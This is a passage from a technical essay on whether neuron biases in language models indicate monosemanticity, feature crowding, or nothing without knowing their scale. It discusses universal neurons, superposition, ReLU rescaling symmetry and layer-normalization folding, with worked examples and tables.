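These results fit the first reading, but the activation statistics cannot show that a neuron responds to only one feature. In the neuron whose feature is present in 1% of inputs, that feature could be replaced with ten unrelated ones, each present in 0.1% of inputs and never together. If each added 6, the distribution of pre-activations would be exactly the same. The two neurons could therefore have identical bias, firing rate, skew and kurtosis.

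Gurnee and colleagues themselves raise a related possibility. They found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate others in the same model, with similar activations but clearly different weights. One of their explanations is that these neurons respond to the same common features, while each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. The neurons would then be polysemantic but still pass the test for universality, because the common features dominate the correlation.

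The comparison also starts with universal neurons and looks at their biases, whereas someone inspecting a new model would want to use a neuron's bias to predict whether it is universal. Even if every universal neuron in the medium-sized GPT-2 had a bias among the most negative tenth of its layer, universal neurons would make up only about 12% of that tenth on average, because so few neurons are universal. In the small GPT-2, the same assumption gives about 42%. Some of the other neurons in that tenth could be monosemantic without being universal, but the statistics of non-universal neurons give little reason to expect many of them.

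Language models also train on a different kind of loss from the toy networks, which may make monosemantic neurons less likely. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argues that a neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. Its example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time and determines the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

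If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other cases. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens. This polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

A negative bias would work equally well for this neuron. If A and B each contribute a weighted input of 1, and C and D each contribute 0.3, a bias of −0.5 filters out the interference from C and D, but the neuron still responds to two features, A and B.

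Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons remained hard to interpret. They note that squared error, the loss that Jermyn and colleagues used, can be equally low for monosemantic and polysemantic solutions. The toy networks also had twice as many neurons as features, while Bricken and colleagues think that a language model's layers probably represent more features than they have neurons. The differences in loss and in the ratio of neurons to features both make it less likely that half of a language model's neurons would be as monosemantic as those in the best toy network.

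### Later replications and tests

The most direct follow-up supports the existence of universal neurons but does not test their link with biases. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five small GPT-2 models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point remained so later, and more than 90% did in the last two layers.

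*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracks the neurons behind a single behaviour at much shorter intervals and finds that they keep changing after the behaviour has settled. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the persistence found in the other study, because the two studies track different sets of neurons.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and found that the models' predictions changed substantially. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons had very little effect. This is surprising, because non-universal neurons are about 95% of the total, and it needs an independent check. Nandan and colleagues did not measure biases or weight norms, so the evidence for the 2024 statistics still comes only from the original three models.

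*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides indirect evidence from the Llama family of language models, whose neurons have no bias. It found that many of the neurons that respond most strongly to particular concepts are polysemantic. Different concepts produced roughly bell-shaped ranges of activation in the same neuron, with limited overlap. A threshold could isolate the concept with the highest range, but not one with a range in the middle.

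A better test would compare a neuron's selectivity with and without its bias. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses two scores that could be a starting point, for small networks whose inputs fall into clusters. The specialization score ignores biases, while the monosemanticity score includes them because it measures how much of a neuron's squared activation comes from inputs in its own cluster. If a neuron scores low on specialization but high on monosemanticity, its selectivity may depend on its bias.

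Other researchers have used the bias as a measure of monosemanticity without testing whether it works as one. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weights, compared several GPT-2 models, and found no consistent relationship between this measure and model size. The method can't be applied to models without biases, as *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) points out.

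These comparisons don't support the first reading, because Yan and colleagues interpret a large negative bias as a sign of crowding among features. The formula they adopt comes from a simple case in which mutually exclusive features share a plane, and the product becomes more negative as the number of features grows.

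## Second reading: a large negative bias marks a layer crowded with features

The formula that Yan and colleagues adopted goes back to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which makes the strongest case for reading a large negative bias as a sign of crowding. Wes Gurnee led this study a year before the one on universal neurons. It argues from word pairs that share neurons to a pattern in the biases of real language models.

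### Word pairs that share neurons

Language models usually read "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. The researchers chose 21 such pairs, including "prime factors" and "blood pressure", and searched the Pythia models for neurons that detect them. For each pair, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the full pair and 8,000 ending in one of its words paired with a different word. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a few neurons' activations whether the pair is present.

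Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on ordinary text they fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so the neuron would look selective to anyone who saw only those examples.

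Several of these neurons together can still identify a phrase. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that fire for "social security" and mostly stay silent when only one of the two words is present. Each responds even more strongly to some unrelated inputs, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

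As an invented example, suppose each of the three neurons receives 1 from each word of a phrase it detects and has a bias of −1.5. It then outputs 0.5 for the complete phrase and zero for either word alone. All three detect "social security", but the first also detects "prime factors", the second "credit card" and the third "blood pressure". Their outputs add up to 1.5 for "social security" and 0.5 for any of the other phrases. The bias doesn't prevent every mistake, because the first neuron also fires for "social factors". But the other two output zero, so the sum is again only 0.5.

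A layer that works this way can detect far more phrases than it has neurons. Each layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which gives about 1.4 billion sets of three. Noise and overlap would make most of these sets unusable, but even a tiny fraction of them could detect many phrases.

To test whether the features were merely rotated away from the neuron axes, the researchers compared single neurons in early layers of the one-billion-parameter Pythia with random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons predicted the word pairs better, so the features are at least partly aligned with neurons. The researchers also argue that there are more features than neurons, but they did not measure this. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has probably learned the names of more people than it has neurons (about five million), and names are only one kind of feature.

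### Why word pairs are easy to crowd together

The paper distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one of two overlapping features is present, and a threshold works well for determining which. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and a threshold is much less useful for distinguishing this from one feature at double strength.

Sparse data makes simultaneous interference rare. If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, about 2% of inputs contain exactly one of them and 0.01% contain both. Making both features ten times rarer cuts the first figure to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. Word pairs never interfere simultaneously, since the current token and the one before it can form only one pair.

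Word pairs are also binary and easy to detect. A neuron can identify one from just the current and previous tokens, so it can respond much more strongly to the right pair than to anything else. Detecting French text requires combining many small pieces of evidence, which produces a graded signal that interference can imitate.

The researchers therefore expected features like "this text is in French" to have their own neurons. They found good candidates, mainly in the middle layers, including one that responds to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. They call these neurons apparently monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to features too rare to appear in a sample.

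### Features on a circle

To show how crowding affects biases, the paper uses a construction that fits any number of features into two dimensions. Exactly one of n features is active at a time, always at strength 1. As in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has its own output unit, and the output is

x' = ReLU(WWᵀx + b)

The feature directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius α, so α is also the length of every unit's weight vector. Let c be the cosine of the angle between neighbouring directions, cos(2π/n). A unit then receives α² from its own feature and α²c from each of its two neighbours, and less from all the others. To recover the input exactly, it must output 1 for its own feature and zero for its neighbours:

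α² + b = 1

α²c + b ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives α²(1 − c) ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are

α² = 1/(1 − c), with b = −c/(1 − c)

| Features n | Cosine c | Squared norm α² | Bias b | Norm × bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 1.447 | −0.447 | −0.538 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 5.24 | −4.24 | −9.69 |
| 20 | 0.951 | 20.4 | −19.4 | −87.8 |

Four features form two opposite pairs and need no bias, while five form the pentagon from the toy network. With twenty, a unit receives 20.4 from its own feature and 19.4 from a neighbouring one, so the bias has to subtract 19.4 to leave outputs of 1 and 0. The weights must be longer to create a gap of 1 between two such similar responses, and the bias must be more negative to bring the lower response to zero. For large n, doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the bias and increases the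 product about eightfold.

The paper gives the product of norm and bias as c/(c − 1), but this expression omits the factor α and equals b alone. The correct products for five and twenty features are −0.538 and −87.8, while the printed formula gives −0.447 and −19.4. The trend the paper describes still holds and is steeper than with the printed formula.

The construction works only if no two features are active at once. With twenty features, if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, its unit receives 19.4 from each and still outputs 19.4 instead of zero after subtracting the bias. The construction also fails for graded features, because a feature below 95% of full strength produces no output. This agrees with the experiments of Elhage and colleagues on graded features, in which no more than five features tended to fit into two dimensions.

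### Norm times bias in seven Pythia models

The researchers then calculated the product of input weight norm and bias for every neuron in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The early layers differed strikingly from the rest, combining large weight norms with negative biases as the circle predicts. The researchers conclude from this that the first quarter of the multi-layer perceptron layers uses substantially more superposition than the others. In the largest model, that would be the first eight of 32 layers.

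The conclusion fits their other findings. Their examples of word pairs that share neurons come from layers 1 to 3 of the one-billion-parameter model (counting from zero), while the apparently monosemantic context neurons are mostly in the middle layers. Elhage and colleagues had also described neurons in the first layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic. So in these models, neurons in the layers with the most negative products seem less likely to be selective than neurons in the middle layers, which is the opposite of the first reading.

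Finding the same pattern in seven models is only somewhat reassuring, because all seven belong to one family and were trained on the same data.

### From the circle to hidden neurons

The weakest step in the argument is the one from the circle to the Pythia neurons. The circle describes how features are stored in the residual stream, the running sum that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It has one output unit per feature, and each unit responds only to its own feature, so it contains no polysemantic neurons. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and call the weight pattern suggestive evidence. They expect a similar mechanism to remove interference when there are fewer neurons than features, and they consider it plausible that a crowded residual stream goes together with crowded neurons.

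The steep growth in the table also depends on having only two dimensions. The same formulas apply in a wider space if c is the largest overlap between a unit's direction and any other. The residual stream of the smallest Pythia model has 512 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the largest overlap among 10,000 random directions in that space is about 0.17, which gives a bias of about −0.2. With a million directions, the overlap is about 0.21 and the bias about −0.27. A hundred times as many features therefore makes the product of norm and bias less than 40% larger. Crowding with mutually exclusive features could explain a large difference between layers only if the features in early layers are much closer together than random directions would be.

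A neuron may need a negative bias to detect word pairs, however many pairs it detects. In the "social security" example, the bias of −1.5 stops the neuron from firing when only one of the words is present. A neuron that detected only this phrase would need the same bias. Strongly negative biases in early layers might therefore reflect token combination, which the researchers themselves consider one of the main functions of these layers, rather than crowding.

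This alternative can't explain the whole pattern either. In Pythia models, the first layer's neurons can't detect word pairs because they receive only the current token. The attention mechanism that brings in earlier tokens runs in parallel with them. This layer makes up most of the first quarter of the smallest model, which has six layers.

According to the paper, something other than superposition could produce the pattern, and networks might also compute with crowded features in ways that barely affect weights and biases, especially if the features are less binary or less exclusive than word pairs. So weaker products in the later layers are poor evidence that those layers are less crowded.

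A negative bias can also be built into a neuron's weights, where measuring b would miss it. *JoMA* (2023), a theoretical analysis of how transformers train, shows single neurons in the two smallest Pythia models firing for unrelated phrases such as "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics". The neurons in its theory have no explicit bias, but training builds a negative "implicit bias" into the weight vector, so that a neuron fires for a given token only if the surrounding tokens match a pattern. One weight vector can hold several such tokens and patterns if they are perpendicular, which makes the neuron polysemantic.

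Pythia uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that gives small negative outputs for moderately negative pre-activations. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that some language models with smooth activations use this range. Removing only the negative pre-activations of a small group of entangled neurons damaged the models' grammar far more than doing the same to control neurons, and the effect involved early layers. A negative bias in such a layer may therefore move a neuron into a range where it still transmits information.

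### Later evidence on early layers

No later study seems to have repeated the norm-times-bias measurement and checked it against an independent count of features. In a later comment on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, one of its supervisors wrote that the results had largely stood the test of time, but gave the word pairs and the French neurons as examples, not the weight statistic.

The closest test uses a different measure. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned features at a time. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

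F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of crowding. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, this measure peaks in the early multi-layer perceptrons and then declines. That supports the claim about early layers without relying on biases, though only for one of the seven models. This evidence also depends on whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the ones the network uses. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) says it is unclear how much the success of such methods at finding interpretable features reveals about superposition.

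Evidence from another model family points the other way. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models with ReLU neurons and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron fired. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Many of the active ones were specialised, and in the largest models a substantial proportion fired almost exclusively for one to five tokens. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors under a stricter test, which also required a neuron to fire nearly every time its tokens appeared. Most detect variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

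Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have fewer concepts per neuron than later ones. Early layers deal with words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a large model can assign neurons to many of them. Later layers deal with too many fine-grained meanings for that. This is almost the opposite of the conclusion about Pythia.

Model size may account for part of the disagreement. Larger OPT models have more silent neurons and more token detectors, and the largest is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia in the earlier study. But the Pythia models showed the same bias pattern over a hundredfold range of sizes, so size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The OPT results also suggest that a layer could have a very negative average bias without being crowded, if it were full of neurons silenced by their biases and each active neuron responded to a single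 word.

Training may give a layer large negative biases for reasons unrelated to the number of features. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) found that the first and last layers of small transformers have sharply different, and in many ways opposite, patterns of sparse firing. Their evidence suggests that neurons stop firing mainly because of training dynamics rather than random accidents caused by unusual inputs.

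## Third reading: a bias means nothing until its scale is known

Most of the evidence for the first two readings is raw biases, or biases multiplied by weight norms. In a ReLU network, either number can change by any positive factor while every output stays the same.

### Rescaling a neuron

The neuron from the opening example has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a bias of −0.5, and it outputs 0.3 for the input (1, 0). If the next layer multiplies this output by 2, the neuron contributes 0.6. With weights of 8 and 6 and a bias of −5, the neuron would output 3, and an output weight of 0.2 would give the same contribution of 0.6.

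The two versions agree on every input, because a ReLU's output scales with its input. If a is the neuron's output weight and λ is any positive number, then

(a/λ) · ReLU(λw·x + λb) = a · ReLU(w·x + b)

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a short proof that this rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged for any neuron in a deep, fully connected network, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the same operation as a symmetry of the network. Each hidden neuron has its own scale factor λ. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "ReLU scale orbit" for the set of parameter settings that these rescalings can reach, all of which compute the same function. A network with 1,024 hidden neurons, like the standard one of Jermyn and colleagues, therefore has 1,024 scales that its outputs do not determine.

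Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by λ turns the raw bias b into λb, so the size of b is arbitrary. The ratio b/‖w‖ doesn't change, and its absolute value is the distance from the origin to the boundary where the neuron starts to fire. The product ‖w‖b grows by a factor of λ². In the example, the ratio is −0.5 in both versions, while the product goes from −0.5 to −50.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which tests a measure of model complexity, notes that the same rescaling symmetry has undermined some measures of how broad a loss minimum is, because rescaling changes their values.

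Rescaling a neuron by λ doesn't change the sign of its bias, because λ must be positive. So the main finding of Jermyn and colleagues, that monosemantic neurons have negative biases and the most polysemantic ones have positive biases, doesn't depend on scale. Neither does the feature strength at which a neuron switches on, −b/g, because the bias b and the weighted input g scale by the same factor. But Jermyn and colleagues also describe the biases as "moderate", which does depend on scale. The neurons in the middle of their ranking had both small biases and small weights, and such a neuron can have as high a threshold as one with a large bias.

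Unlike the bias of a hidden neuron, the readout biases in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues have a fixed scale, because no layer follows their ReLU to compensate for a larger output. The output has to match the strength of a feature, so a readout bias of −0.24 is in the same units as the features. This is why the theory could predict its size. A similar prediction for a hidden neuron would also require knowing the scale of its weights.

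### How training affects the scale

Rescaled versions of a network compute the same function but can train differently. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) trained eight ReLU neurons to imitate a single target neuron. All eight started with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. When their scales also matched, they all learned the target and contributed equally. Wang then gave one neuron a larger output weight relative to its input weights and gave the other seven the opposite imbalance. That neuron learned the target, and the contributions of the other seven shrank to zero.

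A neuron with a large output weight gets a larger gradient on its input weights, so it turns towards the target quickly. This removes most of the error that would have made the other neurons turn. Both networks ended up with the same predictions.

In Wang's example, the silenced neurons' output weights approached zero while their input-weight norms approached about 5.7. His networks have no biases, but the result suggests that a statistic based only on a neuron's input weights and bias can be large even when the neuron contributes nothing to the output.

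Wang's analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow preserves each neuron's imbalance a² − ‖w‖² throughout training. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so in a network with biases the preserved quantity is a² − ‖w‖² − b². The size of a trained bias therefore depends partly on the neuron's initial scale.

Weight decay removes some of this arbitrariness. If it applies to all parameters, a neuron's penalty is proportional to ‖w‖² + b² + a². Rescaling changes the penalty but not the output, so training can lower it for free until

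‖w‖² + b² = a²

Take a neuron with ‖w‖ = 3, b = −4 and a = 1.25. The squares add up to about 26.6. Multiplying w and b by λ = 0.5 and dividing a by λ changes the values to 1.5, −2 and 2.5, and the sum falls to 12.5, the lowest possible for this function. The bias is now half as large, but the threshold b/‖w‖ is still −1.33.

This balance still doesn't make raw biases comparable between neurons. Suppose a second neuron has the same threshold but contributes four times as much to the output. Its balanced values are ‖w‖ = 3, b = −4 and a = 5. Its bias is twice as negative as the first neuron's because of this larger contribution, even though both neurons fire on the same inputs.

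This effect could partly explain the large negative biases of the universal neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the neurons' large weights as a sign of importance. Their conclusion that these neurons fire rarely still holds, because they measured firing rates directly and rescaling can't change those.

In practice, the balance is only approximate. Many training recipes exclude biases from weight decay, so the balanced state is ‖w‖ = |a|. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also adjusts the step size for each parameter, so the quantity that gradient flow conserves no longer stays constant.

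### The fixed scale of GELU

The symmetry is exact only for activation functions like ReLU. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which multiplies a pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Since Φ(λz) differs from Φ(z), dividing the output weight by λ no longer restores the original function.

| Pre-activation | Original GELU output | λ = 10, output divided by 10 | λ = 0.1, output multiplied by 10 |
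|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.154 | about 0 | −0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.500 | 0.260 |

Scaling up the pre-activations makes GELU behave almost like a ReLU, and scaling them down makes it almost a straight line with a slope of one half. GELU's lowest output is about −0.17, at a pre-activation of about −0.75, and below −3 its output is close to zero.

In a GELU network, the size of a bias matters as well as its ratio to the weight norm. A neuron with ‖w‖ = 0.5 and b = −1 has the same ratio as one with ‖w‖ = 5 and b = −10, but when the weighted input is zero, the first outputs about −0.16 and the second outputs almost exactly 0. The second neuron switches on sharply, while the first passes on a graded signal even below its threshold. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* speculates that the curved part of GELU near zero may help models compute more complex functions.

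This suggests that Pythia's early layers may have large weight norms and negative biases because their neurons switch more sharply. Sharp switching would suit detecting word pairs, which are either present or absent. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation against the crowding explanation.

### Measuring the threshold in standard deviations

Dividing the bias by the weight norm corrects for rescaling but doesn't account for the inputs. A neuron with a threshold of 5 almost never activates if its total weighted input rarely exceeds 1, but the same threshold has little effect if that input averages 10.

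Suppose the inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The pre-activation then has mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The standardized threshold is the distance from this mean up to zero, in standard deviations:

t = −(w·μ + b) / √(wᵀΣw)

If the pre-activation is Gaussian, the firing rate is 1 − Φ(t). The three neurons in the table have independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, so the standard deviation of each pre-activation equals ‖w‖.

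| Neuron | ‖w‖ | w·μ | b | b/‖w‖ | Norm × bias | t | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 15.9% |
| B | 10 | 0 | −5 | −0.5 | −50 | 0.5 | 30.9% |
| C | 1 | 6 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −1 | 84.1% |

Neuron A fires least often but has the smallest raw bias. Neuron B has by far the most negative product. Neuron C has the most negative ratio even though it fires on most inputs. Its bias mainly cancels a weighted input that is almost always present.

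Rescaling a neuron multiplies the numerator and denominator of t by the same λ, so t stays the same. Moving a constant from the inputs into the bias doesn't change t either, because t depends only on the distribution of the pre-activation. Researchers can estimate t by running data through the network and recording the mean and standard deviation of each pre-activation. But they can't read it directly from the parameters, as they can with the bias, and that convenience was the bias's original attraction.

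Jermyn and colleagues made a similar comparison when they started some networks with biases near −1. They estimated that a neuron's typical weighted input at the start of training is about the square root of the feature density. At a density of 1/64 that is 0.125, so a bias near −1 sets the threshold at about eight times the typical input, and no neuron fires at first. At a density of 1/4, the same bias would set it at only about twice the typical input.

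For a selective neuron, the Gaussian formula can give an inaccurate firing rate. In an earlier example, a neuron receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a feature present in 1% of inputs adds 6. With a bias of −3, the neuron's standardized threshold t is about 2.5, and the formula predicts that it fires on 0.6% of inputs. It actually fires on 1.1%, and most of those inputs contain the feature. The feature also increases the standard deviation of the neuron's input, so t understates how well the bias filters interference. Measured against the noise alone, the threshold is 3 standard deviations.

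### Batch normalization

Normalization layers change the scale of a neuron's inputs or pre-activation, and how this affects the bias depends on the method. Batch normalization, common in image models, usually acts on the pre-activation z = w·x + b. It subtracts the mean m over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation s, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ(z − m)/s + β

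The bias b is part of both z and m, so it cancels. A bias of −50 before batch normalization has the same effect as a bias of zero. If γ is positive, the ReLU that follows lets a signal through when (z − m)/s exceeds −β/γ. Researchers can therefore read the standardized threshold directly from the parameters. With γ = 0.5 and β = −1, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, whatever the values of w and b.

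After training, the network replaces m and s with fixed averages, so batch normalization becomes an ordinary linear step. Engineers often fold it into the neuron, which then has weights γw/s and a bias of β + γ(b − m)/s. If the stored bias is −50, m is −47 and s is 4, the folded bias is −1.375. The neuron's bias is therefore −50 before folding and −1.375 after, but its standardized threshold is 2 in both cases.

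### Layer normalization and folding

Language models such as GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalization instead, which processes each token's vector separately. It subtracts the average of the vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by its own learned scale and adds a learned shift. According to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, layer normalization can't be turned off after training, unlike batch normalization. The standard deviation is different for every token, so no fixed set of weights can replace the division.

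The learned scale and shift are constant, however, and researchers can fold them into the next layer. If γ and β now stand for the vectors of scales and shifts, and x̂ for the normalized vector before they apply, the neuron's pre-activation is

w·(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (w ⊙ γ)·x̂ + (b + w·β)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The effective weights are w ⊙ γ and the effective bias is b + w·β. Folding can even change the sign of a bias. If a neuron has a stored bias of +0.5 and w·β is −2, its effective bias is −1.5.

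The entries of x̂ always sum to zero, so adding the same number to every effective weight can change the norm but not the neuron's output. We therefore need to subtract the average weight from each one before measuring the norm. From here on, w and b stand for the folded and centred values.

The normalized vector always has a length of √d, so the pre-activation depends on the input only through the angle θ between w and x̂:

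w·x̂ + b = ‖w‖ √d cos θ + b

The neuron's pre-activation is positive when cos θ exceeds −b/(‖w‖√d). The bias sets this minimum cosine, which limits how far the input can point away from the neuron's preferred direction. For d = 1,024, the width of GPT-2 Medium, a neuron with ‖w‖ = 2 and b = −8 has a minimum cosine of 8/(2 × 32) = 0.125. Without centring, an average weight of 0.05 would raise the measured norm to 2.56 and lower the apparent minimum to 0.098.

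Random directions in 1,024 dimensions rarely have a cosine as high as 0.125. Their cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/32, so the threshold is four standard deviations above zero. Real inputs are not random directions, and if they share a common component, their cosines with the neuron's weight vector may exceed 0.125 often or never. A cosine can't be larger than 1, so this neuron could never have a positive pre-activation if its bias were below −64.

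Many newer models use root-mean-square normalization, which divides by the root mean square of the entries but doesn't subtract their average. It usually adds no shift either, so only the scale needs folding. TransformerLens therefore tells users to switch off bias folding and centring for these models. The formula for the minimum cosine stays the same.

### When other active features weaken the signal

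The normalized vector has a fixed length, so each active feature's component generally gets shorter as more features become active. Suppose k features are active at equal strength in perpendicular directions. Their sum is √k times as long as each one, so normalization leaves each with a length of √(d/k). For the neuron with ‖w‖ = 2 and b = −8, if the weight vector points exactly towards one of these features, the pre-activation is 64/√k − 8.

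| Active features | Weighted input from the neuron's own feature | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 56 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 64 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | −1.6 |

The feature is equally strong before normalization in every row, but with 64 active features it no longer exceeds the threshold. Because the bias is fixed, it subtracts a larger share of the signal as more features become active.

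Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small that seem to use this division. When these neurons fire, they add a large component to the residual stream that hardly affects the ranking of possible next tokens. The final layer normalization then divides the stream by a larger number, which brings the token scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. The model applies the same kind of division before each multi-layer perceptron.

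Unlike the signal, the total interference stays about the same size as more features become active. If the other features have nearly random directions, each overlaps with w only slightly. Adding features adds more of these small contributions, but normalization shrinks each one, and the two effects cancel. The standard deviation of the total interference therefore stays close to ‖w‖, which is 2 in this example, so the bias of −8 is about four standard deviations of interference whether 16 features are active or 60.

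This weakens the second reading. In the toy network of Guo and colleagues, which has no normalization, more active features produced more interference, so the best bias became more negative. With layer normalization, additional active features barely increase the total interference but weaken the signal. The neuron's own feature exceeds the threshold only if fewer than d/(b/‖w‖)² features are active, which here is 1,024/16 = 64. So in a layer where many features are active, neurons may need *less* negative biases to respond at all. This calculation assumes that features have random directions and equal strengths, and a few distractors with large overlaps could still require a strongly negative bias.

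### Preprocessing in the two language-model studies

In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues centred the input weights after folding and ranked neurons only within their layer. The ranking removed differences between layers, but not differences in weight norm between neurons. Because they did not divide the biases by the norms, their bias statistic doesn't measure thresholds.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* compared norm times bias between layers and doesn't mention any preprocessing of the weights. Its acknowledgements credit TransformerLens, which folds layer normalization by default when it loads a model, according to its current documentation. TransformerLens can also load the weights unchanged, so we can't tell from the paper alone which version the researchers measured.

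In an unfolded model, halving every scale and shift of a normalization layer and doubling the weights applied to its output leaves the network unchanged, even with GELU. The stored biases stay the same, but each neuron's weight norm doubles, and so does the product of that norm and the bias. If the researchers used stored weights, part of the difference between early and later layers could come from their normalization scales. Repeating the measurement with folded and centred weights would settle this, and reporting b/‖w‖ alongside the product would show whether the thresholds differ as well.

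### Models without biases

Neurons without a bias, like those in the Llama family, can still have thresholds.

A neuron can act as if it had a bias when its inputs are nearly constant along some direction. If every input has a component of 5 along that direction and the neuron's weight on it is −1, the neuron behaves as if it had a bias of −5. The standardized threshold includes this effect through w·μ, even when b is zero. The negative "implicit bias" in the theory of transformer training from the second reading is similar, since it is part of the weight vector.

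A constant direction can arise in several ways. If token embeddings share a common component, the residual stream carries that component to every layer. If earlier layers have output biases, these add up to a constant vector, which TransformerLens can calculate for any layer. Layer normalization can also add a constant through its learned shift.

A neuron's threshold can come from a constant component of the residual stream instead of a true bias. When more features become active, normalization shrinks this component by the same factor as the signal. If a neuron's feature has to exceed half the strength of the constant component, that requirement is the same with 4 active features as with 100. With a fixed bias, the required strength would rise, because normalization would shrink the signal but not the bias.

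Gated layers can also suppress weak inputs. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. If both sums equal the signal's strength s and the gate uses a ReLU, the output is s² for positive s. A true signal of 1 gives 1, but interference of 0.3 gives only 0.09, without any threshold. With the smooth gate function in Llama models, the outputs are about 0.73 and 0.05. Weak instances of the true feature shrink just as much as interference of the same strength.

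The gate can have its own threshold if its weights include a constant direction. Its standardized threshold then shows how often the gate is open, but not what the neuron outputs, because the other side may be positive, negative or close to zero. The two sides can also respond to different features, so the neuron may be selective for a combination of features that neither weight vector shows alone.

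## Does the bias show how many features a neuron responds to?

The first two interpretations conflict. Gurnee and colleagues linked large weights and strongly negative biases to universal neurons, which seem to respond to one feature each. A year earlier, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had treated the same combination as a sign that a neuron responds to many features. Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and Dimitris Bertsimas worked on both studies.

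### Comparing neurons and comparing layers

Both findings can be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Gurnee and colleagues ranked each neuron against the others in its own layer. The earlier study compared whole layers with each other. Here is an invented model with two layers of 1,000 neurons:

| | Selective neurons | Average bias | Other neurons | Average bias | Average of all |
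|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 20 | −4 | 980 | −3 | −3.02 |
| Middle layer | 200 | −1.5 | 800 | −0.5 | −0.70 |
| Both together | 220 | −1.73 | 1,780 | −1.88 | −1.86 |

Within each layer, selective neurons have more negative biases than unselective ones. But the early layer has a much more negative average bias than the later layer and only a tenth as many selective neurons. When all 2,000 neurons are pooled, the unselective ones therefore have slightly more negative biases.

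Real layers could easily look like this. Universal neurons are so rare that they barely affect a layer's average. The most common type of universal neuron, which fires for a single word or word fragment, is found mostly in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium. The word-pair neurons in Pythia were also in early layers. Both types seem to be common in early layers, but they were found in different models, so nobody has shown them together in one layer.

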